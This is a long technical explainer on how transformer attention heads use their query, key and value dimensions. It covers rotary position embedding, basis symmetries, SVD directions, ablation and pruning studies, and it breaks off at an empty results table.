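# Measuring which dimensions of attention heads a transformer uses

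## What are the dimensions of an attention head, and what would it mean to use one?

An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one place in a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. An attention head works with much shorter vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries, and 256 in Google's open-weight model Gemma 7B. Each entry is one dimension of the head.

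Training sets the weights behind every dimension, but the finished model may not need all of them. Some researchers want to know which dimensions matter so they can work out what heads compute. Others want to save memory. A language model stores keys and values for every earlier token, and vectors with fewer dimensions would take up less space.

### From tokens to a head's output

At the start of a layer, the token at position $i$ has a vector $x_i$ with hundreds or thousands of entries. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

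$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Queries and keys determine how much weight each token receives, and values hold the content that the head passes on. Each row of $W_Q$ produces one query dimension, and the rows of $W_K$ and $W_V$ do the same for keys and values.

To score an earlier token $j$ from position $i$, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of dimensions:

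$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The division keeps scores in a workable range. If the entries were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so a 128-dimensional head would typically produce raw scores about 11 above or below zero. *Attention Is All You Need* explains that when scores are very large, the next step, the softmax, barely responds to small changes in them, and training stalls.

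The softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The sum runs only over the current token and earlier ones, because a language model predicts text from left to right. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

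The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, $r_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ to get a vector with as many entries as $x_i$. The model adds the result to the token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They also show that the heads in a layer act independently and add their outputs to the residual stream, although most code computes all the heads in one large multiplication.

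### What one dimension contributes

A dot product is a sum, so the score splits into one product per dimension:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{c=1}^{d} q_i[c]\, k_j[c]$$

For example, a head with four dimensions might have a query of (2, 0.1, −1, 0.5) and a key of (1.5, 3, 2, 0). Multiplying them entry by entry gives 3, 0.3, −2 and 0. These products add up to 1.3, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.65. The key's largest entry, 3, adds very little because it is multiplied by a query entry of 0.1. The third dimension lowers the score, which would be 1.65 without it.

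The softmax is computed from whole scores, each summed over all the query and key dimensions, so changing one of these dimensions can shift the weight on every token and therefore can change every entry of the head's output.

Value dimensions enter at a different point. Entry $c$ of the average depends on value dimension $c$ and on no other:

$$r_i[c] = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j[c]$$

The head then multiplies that entry by the corresponding column of the output matrix. Deleting a value dimension therefore removes one fixed direction from what the head adds to the residual stream, without changing the head's attention weights. Elhage and colleagues describe which tokens a head moves information from as separable from what information it moves. Query dimension 5 is paired with key dimension 5, but neither is specifically tied to value dimension 5.

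### Rotary position embedding

The score so far doesn't depend on the two tokens' positions. Many current models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, supply that information through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced. RoPE groups the query dimensions into pairs and the key dimensions into matching pairs. It treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $p$ turns by $\theta_p$ radians per token, so at position $i$ it has turned by $i\theta_p$.

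The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If $\phi$ is the angle from key arrow to query arrow before rotation, then after rotation the pair contributes

$$\|q_i^{(p)}\|\,\|k_j^{(p)}\| \cos\big(\phi + (i-j)\,\theta_p\big)$$

to the dot product. The positions appear only through the distance $i-j$. Moving both tokens 1,000 places further into a document changes nothing, provided that their queries and keys before rotation stay the same.

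Rotation also changes how the score splits into separate parts. The score is still a sum over single dimensions of the rotated query and key. In terms of the numbers before rotation, however, each query dimension multiplies both key dimensions in its pair, in proportions that vary with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, therefore write the score as a sum with one term per pair. Rotation keeps the length of each pair's arrow the same, but it can change the size of a single dimension within the pair. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors.

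The pairs turn at very different speeds. For a head with $d$ dimensions,

$$\theta_p = \text{base}^{-2(p-1)/d}, \qquad p = 1, \dots, d/2$$

where the base is a constant that the model's designers choose. The original default is 10,000, and Barbero and colleagues name Llama 3 among the models that raise it to 500,000. A 128-dimensional head has 64 pairs, and the formula gives these total rotations over 4,096 tokens:

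| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 4,096 radians (652 turns) | 4,096 radians (652 turns) |
| 17 | 410 radians (65 turns) | 154 radians (25 turns) |
| 33 | 41 radians (6.5 turns) | 5.8 radians (0.9 of a turn) |
| 49 | 4.1 radians (0.65 of a turn) | 0.22 radians |
| 64 (slowest) | 0.47 radians | 0.01 radians |

The fastest pair turns 1 radian per token whatever the base, so a distance of three tokens turns it almost halfway around and roughly reverses the sign of its contribution. The slowest pair behaves almost like a pair without rotation. If its query and key arrows start out aligned, then at a distance of 4,096 tokens it still makes 89% of its full contribution with base 10,000, and practically all of it with base 500,000. Raising the base slows every pair except the fastest. Going from base 10,000 to 500,000 reduces the number of pairs that complete at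 least one full turn within 4,096 tokens from 46 of the 64 to 32.

Because of these speeds, much of the research sorts query and key dimensions by frequency. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) hypothesise that the dimensions in fast pairs are useless for attention over long distances. They reason that when a head must find a fact that could be anywhere in a long document, the distance varies so widely that a fast pair may end up at any angle, and no choice of query and key makes its contribution reliably positive.

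RoPE can make a head favour tokens at any distance, not only nearby ones. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that gives the highest attention weight at exactly that distance. Su and colleagues list a dependence that decays with distance among RoPE's properties, but Barbero and colleagues object that this argument assumes constant query and key vectors, which are rare in practice. A pair's effect depends on the arrows that training has produced as well as on its speed.

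### Where a pair sits in memory

The two dimensions of a pair need not be adjacent in the stored vector. *RACE* (Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for compressing attention heads, describes two common layouts. Code in the style of GPT-J, an early open-weight model, puts the two dimensions side by side, so pair 1 occupies dimensions 1 and 2, and pair 2 occupies dimensions 3 and 4. Llama-style code splits the vector into halves and matches entries across them, so in a 128-dimensional head, pair 1 occupies dimensions 1 and 65, and pair 64 occupies dimensions 64 and 128. EleutherAI's 2021 explainer, *Rotary Embeddings*, gives working code for both. The two layouts produce the same scores as long as the rows of the weight matrices are ordered to match the layout.

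This difference affects how to read a chart of "dimensions 1 to 128". With adjacent pairs, the stored dimensions run once from fast to slow. With split halves, they run from fast to slow over the first 64 dimensions and again over the next 64. The last 16 stored dimensions are then one member of each of the 16 slowest pairs, whereas the last 16 in order of frequency are both members of each of the 8 slowest pairs. Chiang and Yogatama say in a footnote that they number dimensions from fastest to slowest, whatever the storage order.

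Some models also apply RoPE to only part of each query and key. The remaining dimensions have no partner and no frequency.

### Heads that share keys and values

In the original transformer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Most large language models now use grouped-query attention, according to *HydraHead* (2026). *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design, which divides the query heads into groups that each share one set of keys and one set of values. If a layer has only one group, this is the older multi-query attention, and if every head is its own group, it is the original design.

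Sharing shrinks the KV cache, the store of keys and values for earlier tokens that saves the model from recomputing them at each step. Tenison and colleagues give its size as

$$M = B\,L\,S\,H_{kv}\,(d_k + d_v)\,b$$

with $B$ texts processed at once, $L$ layers, $S$ tokens in each text, $H_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, $d_k$ key dimensions, $d_v$ value dimensions and $b$ bytes per number. Consider a model with 32 layers, 32 query heads in 8 groups, 128 dimensions for keys and for values, and 2 bytes per number. It needs 131,072 bytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Without grouping it would need about 52. Halving the key and value dimensions would halve either figure, and it would also cut the arithmetic of comparing queries with keys and averaging values.

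Grouping complicates the question of which dimensions a head uses. Setting a query dimension to zero affects only one head, but setting a key dimension to zero affects every head in the group, which is four heads in this example. The cache stores keys but not queries, so removing dimension 20 from the cached keys to save memory is only an option if all four heads work without it.

### Three senses of "used"

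Researchers who ask whether a model uses a dimension may be asking about the dimension's size, its effect on the head, or its effect on the whole model.

Size is the easiest to measure. One can compute it from the weights that produce a dimension, or run the model on some text and average the size of the activations. Barbero and colleagues justify the second approach for rotary pairs by showing that a pair's contribution to the score can't exceed the length of its query arrow times the length of its key arrow. The contribution can be much smaller than this limit. Arrows of length 4 and 5 can contribute anything between −20 and 20, including 0 when they are at right angles. Even a large contribution has no effect if it is the same for every token, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The size of a query dimension on its own is also partly arbitrary, since doubling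 it and halving the matching key dimension leaves every score unchanged.

One can measure a dimension's effect on a head by switching the dimension off and comparing the head's output before and after. Chiang and Yogatama do this by learning a mask, a set of multipliers that suppresses as many query dimensions as possible while keeping the head's output close to the original. This method accounts for vectors at right angles and for contributions that cancel. However, the result holds only for the texts tested. If those texts don't require the head to attend to tokens far back, the test may miss dimensions that the head relies on in other texts.

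A dimension's effect on the model is its effect on the final prediction or answer. Chiang and Yogatama warn that their mask scores do not establish this effect, because a dimension that strongly alters a head's output may not help the model answer correctly and may even hurt. Other heads add to the same residual stream and can supply the same information, and later layers may not use what the head wrote. The effect also depends on the task, since a dimension that is unnecessary for continuing a sentence may be essential for finding one fact among 20 documents.

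A dimension that is unused in one sense is guaranteed to be unused in the next only if its use is exactly zero. If a query dimension is zero throughout a text, removing it cannot change the head's output on that text, and if no head's output changes, neither does the model's answer. Trained dimensions are rarely exactly zero, so experiments are needed to find how small a dimension must be before the model can work without it.

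## Is a single dimension a meaningful thing to measure?

Removing a dimension and measuring how much worse the model performs gives a result for one set of weights. Another set can compute exactly the same attention scores and give a different result. How much the results can differ depends on whether the model uses RoPE, which limits the ways to rewrite a head without changing its output.

### Rewriting a head without RoPE

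Take any invertible matrix $A$ with as many rows and columns as the head has dimensions. Multiply the query weights by $A$ and the key weights by its inverse transpose:

$$W_Q' = A W_Q, \qquad W_K' = A^{-\top} W_K$$

Every query becomes $Aq_i$ and every key becomes $A^{-\top}k_j$, and the two matrices cancel in the dot product:

$$(A q_i)^\top (A^{-\top} k_j) = q_i^\top A^\top A^{-\top} k_j = q_i^\top k_j$$

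The attention scores stay the same on every text, so the model's output does too. Some models add constant bias vectors to queries and keys, and the same matrices must then multiply those biases, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains.

Suppose a head has two dimensions and compares one query with the keys of two tokens, "Paris" and "the". We replace the two query dimensions with their sum and their difference (second minus first), and the two key dimensions with half their sum and half their difference.

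| | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Key of "Paris" | (3, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Key of "the" | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Attention weight on "Paris" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The same without dimension 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The same without dimension 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Both versions give "Paris" a score of 4 and "the" a score of 0, before the division by $\sqrt{2}$. The two dimensions matter equally in the original, but only dimension 1 affects the scores for this query in the rewritten head.

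Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw the general conclusion that if a rewriting changes a measured quantity but not the model's function, the quantity is a property of the parameterisation and not of the model. Query lengths are an example, and so are the angles between queries, because $A$ can stretch some directions more than others.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) restates an earlier theorem about attention layers without RoPE. Apart from exceptional weight settings, two such layers that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads and in invertible matrices of this kind, one between queries and keys and another between values and the output matrix.

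For values, the rewriting is $W_V' = B W_V$ and $W_O' = W_O B^{-1}$, where $B$ is any invertible matrix. The averaged value vector becomes $Br_i$, and the new output matrix undoes the change. RoPE doesn't rotate values, so the same rewriting works in RoPE models. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at lower numerical precision, uses it to rotate value vectors so that unusually large entries shrink. A value dimension that stands out before such a rotation may look ordinary afterwards, although the model computes the same thing.

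### What RoPE leaves free

RoPE puts a rotation $R$, which depends on the distance between the tokens, between query and key, so the dot product becomes $q_i^\top R\,k_j$. Rewriting the queries with $A$ and the keys with $A^{-\top}$ changes this to $q_i^\top A^\top R A^{-\top} k_j$. For the scores to stay the same at every distance, rewriting a vector and then rotating it must give the same result as rotating it first.

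A matrix that mixes different pairs fails this test because the pairs turn at different speeds. If it moved part of pair 1 into pair 2, that part would then turn at the wrong speed. Within a pair, stretching one dimension fails too. Doubling the first entry of (1, 0) and then making a quarter turn gives (0, 2), but the reverse order gives (0, 1). Reflections also fail, because they reverse the direction of the turn. *FPTQuant* (2025), another method for low-precision storage, therefore uses only scaled rotations for queries and keys:

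$$A_p = c_p \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi_p & -\sin\varphi_p \\ \sin\varphi_p & \cos\varphi_p \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\varphi_p$ is any angle and $c_p$ is any nonzero number. The key pair is rotated by the same angle and divided by $c_p$. Tran and colleagues show that these scaled rotations account for all the remaining freedom between queries and keys. In a 128-dimensional head, the number of free parameters falls from 16,384 to 128, two for each pair.

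The rewriting in the table is a turn of 45 degrees combined with a rescaling, so it remains possible when the two dimensions form a rotary pair. How the pair's contribution to each score is split between its two members is therefore still arbitrary. Such rewriting doesn't change the pair's total contribution or the effect of deleting both members. The length of the query arrow times the length of the key arrow also stays fixed, because $c_p$ cancels. Each length alone can change, and so can pair energy, the sum of squared activations that RACE uses to rank pairs.

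This result requires every pair to have its own frequency. If two pairs turned at the same speed, one could mix them without changing any score. The standard formula never repeats a frequency, but on short texts the slowest pairs turn almost identically. With base 500,000, the 16 slowest pairs in a 128-dimensional head barely turn across 4,096 tokens. A rotation that mixed them would change the scores only slightly, so the boundaries between these pairs are also nearly arbitrary over such distances.

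### Keeping pairs whole

Pairs also matter in practice. To save memory and arithmetic, a head has to drop dimensions before it applies RoPE, so that it never computes or stores them. Tenison and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that this gives the same numbers at every position as dropping the dimensions after the full rotation if and only if the selected dimensions form complete rotary pairs. The theorem assumes that RoPE rotates each pair by an angle other than a multiple of 180 degrees at some position.

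The proof uses the formula for rotating a pair $(a, b)$ by an angle $\phi$. The first member becomes $a\cos\phi - b\sin\phi$, which depends on both original numbers. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The new first number comes entirely from the old second one, so a head that had already discarded the 4 could not produce the −4. Keeping or dropping both members together avoids this problem, because each pair rotates independently of the others.

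The retained pairs must also keep their original frequencies. Tenison and colleagues warn that standard code computes the frequencies from the head's width, so a shortened head would rotate its remaining pairs by the wrong angles.

The theorem doesn't rule out experiments on single dimensions, and a researcher can still zero one query dimension before RoPE and measure the result. The rotation then spreads the other number in the pair over both dimensions, so the head's scores still depend on both key dimensions and the KV cache stays the same size. Zeroing one query dimension after RoPE is a different experiment, because that dimension holds a different mixture of the two original numbers at each token position.

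### Shared keys, unrotated dimensions and normalisation

Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further. If four query heads share one set of keys, changing the keys forces the same compensating change on all four. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives this condition for rescaling, and *GaugeQuant* applies the equivalent rule to rotations of shared values. Pairs also have to be selected per group. RACE pools the activations of all query heads in a group with those of their shared key head, then chooses one set of pairs for the whole group. Different groups in a layer can keep different pairs.

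In models that apply RoPE to only some dimensions, the unrotated ones again allow any invertible change of basis among themselves, but they can't be mixed with rotary pairs. Tenison and colleagues point out that a compression method can keep or drop unrotated dimensions one at a time. These dimensions are thus the easiest to remove individually, but their individual importance also depends most on the choice of basis.

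Some models normalise queries and keys before applying RoPE. A common form divides each vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. Uneven stretching no longer cancels, because it changes the size the model divides by. Rotating a pair preserves that size, but if the pair's two gains differ, rotating before applying them gives a different result from rotating after. Only quarter turns still leave the attention scores unchanged, with the gains swapped to match. Normalisation with unequal gains therefore singles out individual dimensions, up to their order and sign. Normalisation also complicates ablation, because zeroing a dimension makes all the others larger if it is done before the division but not if it is done after.

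### Measuring directions instead

One can avoid the choice of basis by studying the product of the query and key weights. In a head without RoPE or biases, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

The matrix $A$ cancels inside $W_Q^\top W_K$, so every equivalent version of the head has the same combined matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits that matrix into a sum of simple parts:

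$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r=1}^{d} \sigma_r\,(u_r \cdot x_i)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

The vectors $u_r$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_r$. Each part is the product of the singular value $\sigma_r$, the current token's component along $u_r$, and the earlier token's component along $v_r$. There are still at most $d$ parts, but they no longer depend on how the weights happen to split the computation among dimensions.

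In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) learned masks over such directions in GPT-2 Small, an older model without RoPE whose heads have 64 dimensions. They included the biases by appending a constant 1 to each token vector. The query-key matrices had an effective rank of 64, so there were no dimensions to discard based on the weights alone. But the masks had to preserve the model's predictions on only one task at a time. The researchers trained them to minimise the sum of an L1 penalty on the mask and the KL divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities were from the original's.

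| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient in a sentence | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Complete with a larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Choose the right gendered pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues say pruning had minimal impact on the number and pronoun tasks. The pronoun results support this much better than the number results, where the exact-match score was only 0.33. The masks also covered value-output matrices and the model's feed-forward layers, so the percentages include more than queries and keys.

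A large singular value did not guarantee that a direction mattered. The learned mask preserved predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. In one head that helps name the recipient, the mask gave a high value to the 28th direction, which responds strongly to people's names.

Singular directions also have weaknesses. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that each direction may not perform a separate function, and their masks could not select a direction between two singular directions. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied SVD to the activations of heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With controlled prompts, the dominant directions sometimes tracked surface features of the text rather than the calculation the prompt requested. The decomposition also depends on how the token vectors are scaled.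 Many models multiply each entry by a learned gain just before attention, and folding those gains into the weights changes the singular directions without changing any attention score.

With RoPE, the combined matrix becomes $W_Q^\top R\,W_K$, which differs with the distance between tokens, so no single decomposition describes the head. For the same reason, compression methods that store keys along arbitrary directions must rebuild the full keys before rotating them. Tenison and colleagues calculate how much arithmetic each new token in a long text needs, relative to ordinary attention, for a layer with 6 query heads, 2 key-value heads and 128 dimensions per head. With the cache halved, the compression method EigenAttention needs 11.4 times as much as ordinary attention, while keeping half the rotary pairs and half the value dimensions needs 0.5 times as much as ordinary attention.

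Researchers can also use more directions than the head has dimensions. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes training 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features for each of three layers of GPT-2 Small to reproduce the layer's attention weights. Rotating the queries and keys together would leave those weights unchanged, so the training also tested the reconstructed queries against the original keys, and the reconstructed keys against the original queries. A mask then removed over 99.9% of the possible feature pairs, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. Much of that reduction came from features that were never active, but the mask also removed 80 to 90% of the pairs among active features.

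### One direction can need many pairs

Low rank can also appear in the queries and keys that a head produces on real text. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend to a token at a fixed distance, such as the previous one. They selected heads from Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that gave such a token an average weight of at least 0.1, at distances from 0 to 4. For each head, they stacked the pre-RoPE queries into one matrix and the pre-RoPE keys into another, then computed the singular values of each matrix.

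Their first measure is the largest squared singular value as a share of the total:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_l \sigma_l^2}$$

If all queries point the same way, $r_1$ is 1. The second measure is the number of directions needed to reach 95% of the total. In each model, the average $r_1$ over the selected heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. Other heads needed many more directions to reach 95%. The weight matrices of the selected heads also had much higher rank than the queries and keys they produced, so someone inspecting only the weights would have missed the pattern.

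It would be a mistake to conclude that these heads need only one dimension. When all queries are alike and all keys are alike, the score depends only on distance:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{p=1}^{d/2} a_p \cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_p + \phi_p\big)$$

The constants $a_p$ and $\phi_p$ come from the shared query and key. A single cosine repeats after every full turn, so it can't peak at only one distance in a long text. The head gets its peak by adding several pairs' cosines, which line up at the chosen distance. One direction before RoPE can therefore spread over many rotary pairs, and deleting those pairs would destroy the pattern.

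The two measures also describe size rather than effect. A head could have an $r_1$ of 0.95 and still rely on the remaining 5% to tell tokens apart. Rescaling pairs can change $r_1$ without changing any score, whereas the exact rank, the number of nonzero singular values, does not change under any invertible rewriting.

### Choosing what to count

Single dimensions are enough when the question concerns a particular set of weights. If a developer wants to remove query dimensions from a released model, the rewritten versions of that model are irrelevant, and a successful deletion on suitable texts is direct evidence that the dimensions can be removed. If a head works with only 20 query dimensions, it also needs at most 20 directions. But a head may need more dimensions than directions. In the original head in the table, both dimensions appear necessary, although one direction is enough for that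 query.

In RoPE models, comparisons between frequencies are sound because no permitted rewriting moves anything from one pair of dimensions to another. Chiang and Yogatama's question about fast and slow dimensions is therefore about the model itself. Counts of single dimensions are less reliable. If a pair's query vectors before RoPE all lie along one line, rotating the pair can change the number of query dimensions it needs from one to two.

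In a model with standard RoPE, dimension pair 20 rotates at the same speed in every head, so its importance can be compared across heads. Value dimension 20, and query dimension 20 in GPT-2, have no shared meaning across heads. To compare heads in those cases, or to compare two separately trained copies of a model, researchers need to use directions or whole-head outputs.

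## What happens when dimensions are removed?

Researchers can test whether a model needs a dimension by removing it, running the model again on the same texts and measuring what changes. This method, called ablation, began with whole heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) deleted heads one at a time from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when deleted, and deleting 4 of those 8 improved the translations.

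### Deleting a single dimension

To ablate query dimension $c$ after rotation, one computes the queries and keys as usual, sets entry $c$ of the query to zero, and lets the head carry on from there. Every score loses the product $q_i[c]\,k_j[c]/\sqrt{d}$, so the new attention weights are

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\exp\!\big(-q_i[c]\,k_j[c]/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{l \le i} \alpha_{il}\,\exp\!\big(-q_i[c]\,k_l[c]/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

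Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.6, and one dimension adds 1 to its score and nothing to any other token's. Without that dimension, the token's weight falls to 0.36.

Zeroing entry $c$ of every key removes the same products from the attention scores as zeroing entry $c$ of every query, so the two have the same effect on a head with its own keys. Zeroing value dimension $c$ does not change the attention weights, but subtracts $r_i[c]$ times column $c$ of the output matrix from the head's output.

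The divisor $\sqrt{d}$ has to stay the same too. If a head is shrunk from 128 dimensions to 64, code that computes the divisor from the head's width would divide by 8 instead of 11.3, making every score 41% larger. Xin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) keep the original divisor in *RAP*, a method for deleting rotary pairs from trained models, and show that deleting a pair then gives exactly the same scores as setting it to zero.

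### Zero or an average

Setting a dimension to zero may give it an unusual value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary for the model, since nothing in training makes it a neutral setting. For example, if a value dimension stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every token, with a mean of 5.0, setting it to zero removes a contribution of about 5 that later layers have always received. Replacing it with its mean changes the head's averaged value by at most 0.1.

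*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers inputs outside their normal range. In its experiments on heads and feed-forward layers, maintaining good performance required keeping more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with their means.

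For attention dimensions, how much the choice matters depends on which vector one changes:

- **Values.** The weights add up to 1, so substituting the mean leaves the head adding the same fixed amount at every position. Zeroing removes that amount as well.
- **Keys after rotation.** The two methods give identical attention weights. If every key has the same entry $m$, the dimension adds $q_i[c]\,m/\sqrt{d}$ to every score, and the softmax ignores it.
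- **Queries.** An average query entry still multiplies a different key entry for each token, so the head keeps a fixed preference for some tokens over others. Zeroing removes that preference.

Zeroing a dimension tests whether the head can work without it, while substituting the mean tests whether the head needs it to vary. A query dimension that is always close to 2 could therefore look essential when zeroed and useless when replaced by its mean. For shrinking the KV cache, the zeroing result is the relevant one, because a deleted key dimension contributes nothing to the attention score.

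The mean can also be an unusual value. A dimension that is always either −3 or 3 may average 0, a value it never has. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) favors the mean as a stand-in for missing information, but notes this kind of problem and mentions random samples as an alternative. Resample ablation replaces the value with one from another text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, or prediction error.

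### Estimating the cost from gradients

A model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 dimensions per head has 131,072 query dimensions. Chiang and Yogatama needed 3 to 5 hours on one GPU to generate answers for a single setup of their question-answering test. Testing every query dimension separately at that speed would take 45 to 75 years.

Gradients provide a faster estimate. Multiply a dimension by a number $m$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 after deletion. The slope of the loss at $m = 1$ predicts the effect of going to 0:

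$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}$$

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives this slope for every dimension at once. Michel and colleagues scored heads this way, averaging the absolute value of the slope over many texts so that a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others would not score zero.

RAP uses a related quantity, the empirical Fisher score. For the weight that connects input entry $n$ to key dimension $c$, it is the average squared gradient over a set of calibration texts:

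$$F_{c,n} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K[c,n]}\right)^2\right]$$

Xin and colleagues relate it to the cost of deletion with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in loss from the slope and curvature at the current weights. They assume that the slope term and all terms beyond curvature are negligible. They also replace the full curvature matrix with the Fisher scores, which leaves out every interaction between weights. Deleting a pair changes each of its weights by $-W_K[c,n]$, so the estimate becomes

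$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{p\ \text{removed}} s_p, \qquad s_p = \sum_{c \in p} \sum_n F_{c,n}\, W_K[c,n]^2$$

The damage from deleting several pairs is then the sum of the damage from deleting each one separately, and the best choice is to keep the pairs with the largest $s_p$.

In practice, RAP ranks pairs by a simpler score, the sum of $\sqrt{F_{c,n}}$, which omits the weights. Xin and colleagues compared the two rankings on all 256 key-value heads of Llama 3 8B. On average, the rank correlation was 0.67, and the 70% of pairs kept under each ranking overlapped by 85%. They did not test the full pruning method with $s_p$, so it's unclear which score predicts the damage better.

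Gradients and Fisher scores describe the effects of small changes, but deleting a dimension can be a large change. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and scores them 10 and 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.99995, and small changes to its score barely affect this weight. If one dimension contributes 12 to the first token's score, deleting it should lower the weight by about 0.0005, based on the slope. In fact, the score becomes −2 and the weight falls to 0.12. This is why Xin and colleagues call their formula an estimate rather than a bound.

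Checking the estimate therefore requires actually deleting dimensions. Xin and colleagues deleted key and value dimensions from Llama 3 8B and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 8.28 to 8.85 with 10% of these dimensions deleted, to 11.65 with 20%, and to 28.9 with 30%. About nine GPU-hours of retraining lowered the 30% version's perplexity to 9.12, but it still scored only 51.4 on five long-context tasks from the LongBench benchmark, compared with 60.0 for the original model.

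The figures before retraining come from a version that split one budget between keys and values according to their Fisher scores. This favoured values too much, which Xin and colleagues attribute to their short calibration texts of 1,024 tokens. When they removed half of all dimensions, keys kept only about 21% of theirs. With 30% removed, the same version scored 43.4 on LongBench after retraining, 8 points below a version that gave keys and values equal budgets. That gap comes from one run of each version, and including an anomalous earlier result would narrow it to about 3 points.

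The effect of deleting dimensions also varied by layer. Halving the dimensions of one layer at a time gave an average perplexity of 10.8 for the first four layers, 9.0 for the last four and 8.6 for those in between. Halving the dimensions of layer 2 gave a perplexity of 13.4.

Xin and colleagues also ran KVPruner, a method that deletes single key dimensions without regard to rotary pairs. With 30% removed and the same retraining, its perplexity was 397 and its LongBench score was 3.4. Giving each remaining dimension its original frequency did not fix this. Most of the damage would not show up in a test using only short multiple-choice questions, on which KVPruner still got 59% right, compared with 64% for RAP and 68% for the original model.

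### A toy head with and without RoPE

RAP's Fisher scores are higher for slow pairs than for fast ones. Chiang and Yogatama had already used a single artificial attention head with 128 dimensions to test whether RoPE itself causes such a difference.

The experiment used 1,000 sets of a query, a key and a value, whose vectors were trained directly. In each trial, the head received one query and 128 of the key-value pairs, and had to return the matching value. Positions ran up to 2,048. One version of the head was trained with RoPE and one without.

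With RoPE, training made the query and key entries smaller in the fast dimensions. Removing the fastest dimensions barely changed the loss, but removing the slowest ones raised it sharply. The version without RoPE showed neither pattern. Since the two versions differed only in RoPE, this is good evidence that RoPE can cause a head to make little use of its fast dimensions.

The task was also close to a worst case for those dimensions. The correct value depended only on which query the head received, not on the key's position, so sensitivity to position could only hurt performance. Heads in a language model also have to do tasks such as finding the previous token, which fast pairs are well suited to.

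### Fast and slow dimensions in retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama then tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered 2,655 questions. Each question came with 20 documents, and the only one containing the answer was in 1st, 10th or 20th place.

The researchers masked dimensions only in retrieval heads, which attend from the current position to needed information far back in the text. They scored each head by how much attention went from the question and answer to the instruction and documents, excluding the first token, and selected heads that scored above 0.5. The score doesn't measure whether a head attends to the right document.

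The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three document positions:

| Dimensions masked | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
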